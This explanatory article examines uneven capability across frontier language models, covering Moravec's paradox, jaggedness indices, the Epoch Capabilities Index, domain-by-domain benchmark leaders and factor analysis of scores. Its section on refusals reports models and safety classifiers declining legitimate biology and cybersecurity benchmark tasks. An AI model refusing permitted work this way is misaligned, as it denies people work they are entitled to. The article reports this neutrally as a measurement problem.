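# Uneven ("jagged") capability in frontier language models, and whether one model can be best at every task

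## What uneven capability means, and what it would take for one model to be best at everything

Uneven capability, or jaggedness, is the tendency of an AI model to perform at expert level on some tasks and poorly on others that look similar or easier. Researchers use the word mostly for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Rival models can also have different strengths, so that one writes better software while another reads charts more accurately. Whether a single model could be best at every task depends on how large and lasting those differences are.

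### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developers set by training. A frontier language model is one of the most capable available at a given time.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next word, or piece of a word, more accurately. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a scoring process grades the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever earned high grades. In one form of reinforcement learning, a computer checks the answers automatically, as it can for mathematics and code puzzles. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that this form had become a major new stage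 of training that year (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's capability profile is its results listed task by task, rather than a single overall score. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and steps to follow. Scaffolds complicate comparison because a model that multiplies badly on its own may multiply perfectly with a calculator.

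A general model is one set of trained weights offered for all kinds of task. Specialised systems come in three kinds:

- a model trained for one domain, such as OpenAI's former Codex series for programming;
- a general model inside software built for one domain, such as a legal research tool with access to case law;
- a program built for one task that contains no language model, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else.

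### Where the idea came from

The roboticist Hans Moravec described uneven capability in computers before language models existed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence-test problems, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reprints the passage and Moravec's explanation. He argued that evolution had about a billion years to refine perception and movement but perhaps less than 100,000 years to work on abstract thought, so reasoning seems hard to people only because they are still bad at it.

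Moravec's 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* describes how research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their pure reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while their best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Because these were separate programs that shared no training, the contrast showed which skills engineers could build, but not whether the skills of a single system would rise and fall together.

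Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody had ever tested the paradox. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, including those easy for both people and machines (measuring the brightness of an image) and those hard for both (predicting stock prices). Researchers leave such tasks out because they find them uninteresting, and among the tasks that remain, those easy for people seem hard for machines and vice versa. He also pointed to object recognition, once a standard example of a skill that machines lacked, where performance rose sharply around 2012 and 2013.

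His is a good objection to any general rule that tasks hard for humans are easy for AI and the reverse. It is weaker against the milder claim in Erdil (2024), *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, that how hard a task is for humans is at best weakly correlated with how hard it is for AI. Erdil's examples are multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, and picking out the cats in a photograph, which they couldn't do until the 2010s.

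The word "jagged" entered the discussion in 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper dated 22 September. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied management consultants who worked with or without GPT-4, and proposed that AI has a "jagged technological frontier". Tasks inside it are easy for AI, while others that seem about as difficult are beyond its ability. The journal version, published in March 2026, defines the frontier more in terms of workers' results, which AI assistance improves on some tasks and worsens on others. Both definitions compare AI's performance with what people expect to be difficult.

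Karpathy used the term in a post titled *Jagged Intelligence* on 25 July 2024. He described models of the time that could solve complex mathematics problems but answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Others could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. He did not think the problem was fundamental. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied within three minutes to point out the earlier paper, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it.

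### Two questions that share one word

Karpathy's complaint was that models differ from people, whose knowledge and problem-solving skills, he wrote, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, makes the same contrast in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She writes that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in people, but not in AI.

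Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turn this idea into a measurement. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation (the typical spread of people's scores). The result, called a z-score, is positive where the model beats the average person in the comparison group and negative where it falls short. They cap extreme z-scores, for example at 3 in either direction. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across tasks. They compare the model with a group because nobody is equally good at everything, and they call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the group's. A model that outperformed people by the same large margin on every task, measured in z-scores, would have an index of zero.

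Their worked example compares two generations of Google's Gemini on two benchmarks, AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Gemini 2.5 Pro had z-scores of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, which gives an index of 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and the authors offer the figures only as an illustration.

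The example also raises the separate question of whether competing models are strong at different tasks. Gemini 3 Pro was still uneven by human standards, but it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on both benchmarks, so someone who cared only about those two scores would have had no reason to keep the older model. Two models can be equally uneven compared with people and still share the same strengths and weaknesses, in which case the stronger model may be better at every task.

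Rival models can have different strengths only if at least one of them is uneven relative to people. If every model had a jaggedness index of zero, each profile would be a flat line, and the model with the highest line would be best at every task. But models that are uneven relative to people do not necessarily have different strengths from each other, and only differences between models directly affect whether one can be best at everything.

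### Leading on average and dominating

Model A dominates model B if A is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A model can have the highest average score without dominating the others. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for three models on four tasks.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 90 | 60 |
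| Reading charts | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| Legal drafting | 80 | 70 | 72 |
| **Average** | **80** | **75** | **73** |

Model A has the best average and the best score on two of the four tasks. But B is ten points better at mathematics and C is twenty points better at reading charts, so A dominates neither. Someone who used the best model for each task would average 87.5, compared with 80 for someone who used only A.

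A's lead also depends on counting the four tasks equally. If half of a firm's work is reading charts and the rest is split evenly among the other three tasks, Model A averages 76.7 and Model C averages 78.7. The firm should then prefer C, even though C has the lowest equal-weight average in the table. If A dominated C, no choice of weights could put C ahead. A table of averages therefore cannot show that one model is best for everyone, because that requires dominance or something close to it.

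*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows how an average can mislead even about a single model. Gans compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with the model unreliable on the long spans between them. If two-metre and eight-metre spans alternate, the average span is five metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the eight-metre spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. Gans argues that users need to know how reliable a model is on their particular task, which a mean score does not show.

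Strict dominance is hard to demonstrate in practice, partly because luck affects scores. Suppose two models of exactly equal ability are compared on ten benchmarks, with independent random errors and no ties. The chance that either of them leads on all ten is only 1 in 512. So when each of two models wins some benchmarks, that is weak evidence that they have different strengths. Large gaps that reappear on new tasks of the same kind are much better evidence. It is also a mistake to infer dominance from a list of benchmarks that a developer has chosen. Google's release of Gemini 3 included a table in which the model led on nineteen varied benchmarks, which is impressive but doesn't show that it leads on tasks outside the table.

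### Why one model might win anyway

The case for one model being best at everything begins with what happened to language software between about 2018 and 2023. Developers had commonly built separate programs to translate, to summarise, or to judge whether a review was favourable, but general language models then replaced many of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how models trained merely to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text overtook specialised models on one language task after another. The argument is that if models trained this way could replace so many specialised ones, a better model of the same kind might replace the rest.

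OpenAI has put this hope into its product plans. In February 2025, its chief executive Sam Altman said the company hated its menu of models as much as users did and wanted to return to "magic unified intelligence" (Fortune, 2025). In the fuller text that Willison reproduces, the goal is systems "useful for a very wide range of tasks". By August, GPT-5 was billed as "one unified system" that gives "the best answer, every time", according to the launch report in Fortune (2025). The company later folded its specialised programming model into the general one. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* dates the merger to GPT-5.4 and describes GPT-5.3, from February 2026, as the last version with a standalone Codex model.

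Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, which differ in what it would take for one model to be best at every task. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability improves everything at once. Models would then rank in the same order on every task, and the top model would be best at all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities that must be improved separately, and models get better at everything only because developers invest in all of them. Benchmark scores would rise together in both worlds. One company could still lead on every task in the contingent world, but it would have to outdo its rivals on each ability separately.

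This history is good evidence that general models can beat specialised systems at language tasks, but poor evidence that one general model will beat all the others. The programs that lost out were narrow, while a frontier model's main competitors today are other general models, built by similar methods at similar cost. The Codex merger is also poor evidence of this, since a company can combine two of its own models without overtaking a rival in either field. A "unified system" need not even be a single model, because software behind one chat window can pass different requests to different models.

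Several kinds of evidence can help answer the question. Benchmark comparisons test most directly whether different models lead in different domains, but only on tasks that someone has found a way to score. Statistical analysis of many scores can measure how well one number predicts the rest, but we would expect a good fit in both of Epoch AI's worlds. Comparisons with people show where a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from a human's, which helps in deciding what to delegate but not much in choosing a model. Trials on real work can show whether a model that does well on a benchmark also does well at a job with unclear instructions and several connected steps.

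Training experiments come closest to showing causes, because researchers can change which tasks a model is trained on and measure how its other skills change. Comparisons between general models and specialised systems test whether general models have also displaced narrow programs outside language. Routing studies send each request to one of several models and compare the results with those of the best single model. If even a very good choice of model for each request gained almost nothing, one model would be enough for that workload, whether or not it beat the others on every benchmark.

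## Which current models lead in which domains

In late 2026, no model has the best score in every domain. OpenAI's top models are especially strong in mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models have long been relatively strong in software engineering. Models from Google and Meta have led in biology and cybersecurity, probably in part because they refuse fewer requests. Many of the gaps between the top models are small, and some are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

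OpenAI's most capable line is Astra, and its cheaper line is Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. Anthropic's most capable public line is Claude Fable, followed by Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. Google's Gemini 4 family includes Carbon, Neon and Argon, and Meta's best model is Muse Wonder Full.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and some benchmarks are much harder than others. A simple average of a model's scores would therefore depend heavily on which benchmarks somebody had run. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from all the available results. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, because its purpose is to capture a broad ability that helps with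 many tasks (whether models have such an ability is a separate statistical question). The core of the method is one formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. It gives a model an ECI only if at least four benchmark results are available.

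On an invented benchmark with a difficulty (D) of 150 and a slope (α) of 0.1, a model with a capability (C) of 160 has a predicted score of 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. A model three points more capable should score 79%. Near the top of the benchmark, the same three points make almost no difference, since a model at 190 should score 98.2% and a model at 193 should score 98.7%. Scores on benchmarks that are far too easy or far too hard for the models being compared are therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

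Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a domain-specific version of the index that uses the same formula. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then estimates a new C for each model using only its scores on mathematics benchmarks or only its scores on software engineering benchmarks. It chooses the C that minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small term that discourages extreme values.

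Suppose the invented model takes two mathematics benchmarks with difficulties of 150 and 165, both with a slope of 0.1. Its general capability of 160 predicts scores of 73% and 38%. If it scores 82% and 50% instead, a capability of 165 fits both results, so its mathematics ECI is 165. This means it does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 165.

ECI scores compare a model only with other language models. A model whose mathematics ECI is higher than its software ECI has a larger advantage over other models in mathematics than in software. Software tasks may still be easier for it, and the two scores don't show how it compares with a human mathematician or programmer.

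For a similar reason, the domain scores cannot show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software over several years. Epoch estimates how hard a benchmark is from the general capability of the models that do well on it. If every model became better at mathematics, Epoch's calculation would mostly change its estimates of how hard the mathematics benchmarks are, and the typical model's mathematics ECI would stay close to its general ECI. Epoch's scaling makes all the domain scores rise at the same overall pace, but they can still show one model, or one company's models, moving ahead of the rest in a domain.

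### Mathematics and software engineering

Before the November releases, GPT-6 Astra had the highest general ECI, at 166. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, written for Epoch AI, gives separate scores by domain. Astra's ECI was 170 in mathematics, a record, but 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167, so on these estimates neither model is better at everything.

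The split is older than these two models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* compared the general and domain scores of successive Claude models. In most generations, the software score was above the general score and the mathematics score was below it. The software advantage remained in recent models, but the mathematics gap may be narrowing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored within one point of their general scores in mathematics.

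Individual benchmarks from a year ago show the same pattern. Epoch AI's model page *GPT-5.2* compares that model, from December 2025, with rivals released a few weeks earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, against 74% for GPT-5.2. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, GPT-5.2 scored 32% and Opus 4.5 5%. Gemini 3 Pro beat both on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 93% against 91% for GPT-5.2 and 86% for Opus 4.5. The gap in mathematics is far wider than the other two.

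Whether a gap of two or three ECI points is meaningful depends on the uncertainty in the domain scores. Epoch estimates this uncertainty by repeating each score's calculation about 10,000 times. Each time, it uses a slightly different plausible set of benchmark difficulties and slopes, and resamples the model's own results so that some count more than once and others drop out. The reported interval covers the middle 90% of the resulting scores.

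The general index has 90% intervals too, and they are wide. For three of the leading models of summer 2026, Epoch AI gives these values:

| Model | General ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

Each interval extends about three points either side of the estimate. If the errors of two such models were independent, a gap between them would have to be about four points to fall outside the 90% range of chance differences. If GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 have intervals of similar width, Astra's two-point lead overall and Fable's three-point lead in software are both within that range. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores is better evidence of real unevenness, but it is still uncertain because domain scores use fewer benchmarks and usually have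 wider intervals.

The estimates also change as Epoch adds data. Its summer table put Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 150.0. By late November they were at 153 and 152. The gap had shrunk from three points to one although neither model had changed, so a two-point lead could disappear in the same way.

The record across Claude generations is therefore stronger evidence than the latest comparison, as random error would be unlikely to favour software in one generation after another. It isn't conclusive, because successive models are often tested on the same benchmarks, and any peculiarity of those benchmarks would affect the results each time.

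The newest models have since raised the highest ECI, which was 173 in late November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the top pair, though neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

### Eleven domains of difficult work

Mathematics and software are among the easiest domains to score automatically. The research firm SemiAnalysis released a broader benchmark, GDPx, at the start of November 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, the firm built the benchmark's 206 tasks in 11 domains with 14 specialist partners. The tasks are agentic, meaning the model must carry out several steps of work instead of answering one question.

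Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the best models repay their cost. So they included fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The overall ranking therefore reflects this particular mix of work.

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, but only 12.0%. Gemini 4 Carbon followed at 10.9%, GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%, Muse Wonder Full at 9.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 8.5%. The lead changed hands from one domain to the next:

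| Leading model at launch | Domains |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Quantitative trading, hardware design, chip design |
| GPT-6 Astra | Recursive self-improvement (AI research that improves AI), materials science |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Biology, software engineering |
| Muse Wonder Full | Cybersecurity |
| No clear leader | Finance, law |

Nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law, so those tasks were too hard to show which model is best at financial or legal work. The launch article's summary of domain leaders omits the eleventh domain, alignment, which covers work on making AI systems behave as intended. Some wins were decisive, such as GPT-6 Astra's in recursive self-improvement, but Carbon only narrowly won in software engineering. Domains average about 19 tasks, so solving one more raises a domain score by roughly five percentage points, and a narrow win could easily be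 reversed on a new set of tasks.

The overall order changed within a month. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first at 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second at 16.4%. Carbon was still the best Gemini 4 model, now fifth at 10.9%, and Gemini 4 Neon was sixth at 10.1%.

We can roughly estimate the role of chance in these gaps by treating the 206 tasks as a random sample of such work and the models' errors as independent. Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable is then smaller than its standard error (the typical size of random error), which is about 3.8 points. Astra's 8.4-point lead over Carbon is more than twice its standard error of 3.5 points. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, because all the models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Even so, the evidence that Astra is better than Carbon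 on this mixture of work is much stronger than the evidence that it is better than Fable.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on SemiAnalysis's tasks but was relatively weak in software engineering. Its predecessor had the same weakness on Epoch's software benchmarks, which were built separately, so the weakness is unlikely to be an accident of either set of tasks. The evidence that Claude models are better at software is less consistent, since Carbon was slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 in that domain at launch.

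Kan and colleagues also found that models from the same family sometimes had very similar peaks and troughs across the 11 domains. If the peaks were due to chance alone, models from the same family would be no more alike than unrelated models. The similarity suggests that something in how a company builds its models gives them a lasting profile, although shared refusal policies would have the same effect.

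The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in its composite index, the reverse of their order on GDPx. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows Fable ahead in physics reasoning, factual accuracy and a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science, where models carry out scientific research workflows. It also leads in building interactive 3D scenes, where it scored 1,318 to Fable's 1,271 in human graders' ratings, and in an early robotics benchmark, where it scored 79 to Fable's 75. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 78 on the robotics benchmark, so Astra's result there may reflect a strength of the GPT-6.2 family.

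Claude models have a clear lead on one benchmark of office work but not on another. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests tax work in which a model must search client records and notice problems that the client may have missed. An attempt passes only if it reaches 95% on a detailed marking scheme. Claude models took the top three places, with pass rates of 10.8% for Sonnet 5.5, 9.6% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Opus 5.5, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On GDP.pdf, Surge AI's benchmark of questions about professional documents, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.0% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%, ahead of Sonnet 5.5 at 31.4% and Opus 5.5 at 30.6%, but Surge AI ranks all four joint first.

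### When a low score reflects a refusal

A model's scores across domains depend partly on what its developer allows it to do. AI companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, and many also run safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests or answers and block some of them. Most benchmarks contain only legitimate tasks, but those in biology or cybersecurity can look enough like an attacker's work to be blocked. Testers score a refused task as zero, the same as a failed one, unless they make an exception.

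Refusals can lower a score substantially. Suppose a model could solve 40% of a set of biology tasks but refuses half of them, regardless of difficulty, and so scores 20%. A less capable model that can solve 30% and refuses none will score 30% and appear better at biology. The second model is still the better choice for a user who needs the work done, but the first model's lower score doesn't show that it understands biology poorly.

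SemiAnalysis encountered this problem in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Carbon led in biology at launch, and Neon led later. Kan and colleagues attribute both leads at least partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refusing more often. They also cite Muse Wonder Full's clear lead in cybersecurity as an example of why safety classifiers matter when choosing a model.

Kan and colleagues also published a second ranking without the three domains, to separate ability from refusal policy. In the November update, this ranking also gave partial credit in finance and law, where the main ranking counts only complete success. OpenAI came first in both November rankings, so refusals do not explain its lead. Kan and colleagues defend the main ranking as a guide to how useful the models are and the second as a fairer measure of intelligence.

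Refusals can move from one part of a system to another. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra's classifiers are weaker than GPT-6 Astra's, but the new model itself declines some tasks the old classifiers would have blocked. A tester who looked only at classifier blocks would think the new system is more permissive than it is.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how much test results depend on the tester's choices. Anthropic offered a fallback that sent requests flagged by its safety system to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) enabled the fallback, which was triggered on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. With that help, Fable 5 ranked first overall and scored highest on five of the index's ten benchmarks.

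*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares several testers' methods. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but ranked significantly lower when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. However, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and still got the highest score recorded up to then.

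A fallback score is useful because it shows what a customer would get with fallback switched on, but it is the combined score of two models.

Unevenness caused by refusals differs from unevenness in skill. A company can loosen a classifier, or exempt approved biologists from it, without teaching its model any biology, though it may have good reasons to keep the restriction. As long as companies restrict different requests, a model could be the most capable in every domain and still lose some of the comparisons that matter to users.

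### The same two companies lead almost everywhere

The domain tables may overstate how much the leading model varies by domain. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top two places in the Epoch and Artificial Analysis indexes and on GDPx, and they took the first four places in the November GDPx update. Kan and colleagues place Gemini clearly behind both companies in virtually all of the domains, and they describe Astra and Fable as "decisively above all other models" in raw intelligence. On this reading, the frontier consists of two very strong general models with minor differences between them, and all other models are behind.

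In the Artificial Analysis results, GPT-6.2 Astra comes second only to Fable in physics reasoning and factual accuracy, and Fable comes second to Astra in 3D work. A user who picked either model would be close to the best available score on all of those benchmarks. The leading models' overall margins over other companies' models are also modest on some measures. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 59, and its figures imply about 62 for Astra.

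But two companies sharing the lead does not mean that one model is best, and the near-ties do not extend to every kind of work. On Surge AI's tax benchmark, Fable 5.1 passed twice as many attempts as GPT-6 Astra, which also finished behind Meta's Muse Wonder and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. This result would have been hard to predict from overall rankings, since GPT-6 Astra was then at the top of Epoch's index.

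A customer would usually have lost more performance by staying with last month's version of either leading model than by choosing the wrong company. On GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9.7 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 scored 7.9 points higher than Fable 5.1. Some of those gains may come from changes in what the models refuse, but both are far larger than the 2.9-point gap between the two new models.

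## Do benchmark scores reflect one ability or several?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. In most studies, a single dimension accounts for half to nine-tenths of the variation in scores, depending on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. The rest is partly noise and partly real specialisation. This remaining variation matters most when comparing models that are about equally strong overall, as the current leaders are.

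### Correlation and the general factor

A rank correlation measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of models, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks, with each pair sharing at least five models. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in a different category almost as well as on another in the same category.

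If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 still put nearly a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same kind of pattern in people. Scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed that one underlying variable, general intelligence or *g*, explained the correlation. A single dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

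### How researchers count dimensions

The usual method is principal component analysis. It starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and works as follows:

1. Rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. This stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating.
2. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
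3. Find the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first. This is the second component, and so on.

If all the benchmarks are positively correlated, the first component usually gives them all positive weights, so it resembles an overall average. In the simplest case, where every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is:

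(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair among 17 benchmarks has a correlation of 0.73, the first principal component explains (1 + 16 × 0.73) / 17, or 75%, of the variance in standardized scores. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would explain 6% with 17 benchmarks but 25% with four. A study with few benchmarks therefore tends to report a larger share.

Factor analysis is a related method that separates the variation in scores that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each benchmark, which includes random error. The main shared dimension is called the general factor. Some studies report the percentage of all variation that this factor explains, while others report the percentage of only the shared variation, so their figures are not directly comparable.

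Even a table of random numbers has a largest component. Researchers therefore often use parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on many random tables of the same size. They keep a component from the real data only if it is larger than its counterpart in a set share of the random tables, typically 95%.

### The evidence for one dominant dimension

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied this approach to language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation, by Krakauer's account. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because the tests mostly measured acquired knowledge and skill.

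Studies of newer models have found similar or larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks and found that the first component explained 79%. Both studies took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the second using a July 2026 version, so their results are not independent. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the share was almost 70%, although up to three components were larger than chance would produce.

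Epoch AI found that the first component explained less of the variation in scores, about half, perhaps because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied. The component's weights were all positive and fairly even: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (science questions), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

Another way to test for redundancy is to hide some scores and try to predict them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) did this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, using public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23% of the possible scores. Their predictions were most accurate, with a typical error of 4.6 points, when they described each model with just two numbers. They could also predict the rest of a model's published scores from its results on only five benchmarks, with a typical error of 3.9 points.

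This could save developers a lot of testing. But an error of four or five points is larger than many of the gaps between leading models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 by three points on SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark score estimated from two numbers is therefore roughly right, but often too imprecise to tell which of two strong models will do better.

### Why mixing old and new models raises the correlation

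Most of these datasets cover several years, and newer models are usually better at everything. This can produce a high correlation between benchmarks even if the best models of any one year have different strengths. The invented scores below are for two companies, P and Q, that each release one model a year.

| Year | P: programming | P: mathematics | Q: programming | Q: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
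| 2023 | 20 | 14 | 15 | 19 |
| 2024 | 40 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| 2025 | 60 | 54 | 55 | 59 |
| 2026 | 80 | 74 | 75 | 79 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between programming and mathematics is 0.98, and the first component accounts for 99% of the variation. Yet P has led in programming and Q in mathematics every year. If we subtract each year's average from that year's scores, the correlation falls to −1. A customer choosing a model in 2026 would still have to choose between programming and mathematics, though an analyst who saw only the 0.98 correlation might conclude that a single ability explains everything.

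Real models are less extreme than this. Krakauer studied 19 models on five benchmarks, and removing the trend over time reduced the share of variation explained by the first component from 90% to 77%. All the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the main factor explained 59.6% of the shared variation, down from 74.5%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

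Model size has a similar effect, since large models tend to beat small ones at everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) looked at 19 reasoning tasks on a leaderboard of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

Even among models released at about the same date, those that are better at one task tend to be better at others, so the general factor is more than a side effect of progress over time. But these samples include small, cheap models as well as flagships, and a correlation across that wide a range is weak evidence for how the two or three best models rank.

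### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also divided the models by release date, which largely avoids the problem of mixing generations. On four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding, he found:

| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

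He suggests that companies first improved their models in the same way, with more data and larger networks, and then began to specialise, for instance by training models to reason at length before answering.

The fall to 64% is weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models, too few for Krakauer to run a parallel analysis. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period, which removes any real relation between the benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% one time in twenty. Large components arise by chance even more often with four models, so the figure is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none.

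A comparison on five benchmarks is somewhat better, with seven models in each of the first two periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Specialisation could explain the fall, but so could the rise in average scores from 59% to 80%. As models bunch near the top of a benchmark, their differences in overall ability shrink, so the same amount of specialisation and noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. The second component was no larger than chance would produce in either period.

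### "Claudiness" and other smaller dimensions

Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant, but it can be interpreted. Tests of agents, such as The Agent Company (simulated office work) and OSWorld (operating a computer), have positive weights, while tests of video understanding, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath have negative weights. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

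*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, found a related pattern in the index's prediction errors. It assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but chose the assumption because it was simple and they wanted to see whether it would be useful. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Both analyses use Epoch's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were separate.

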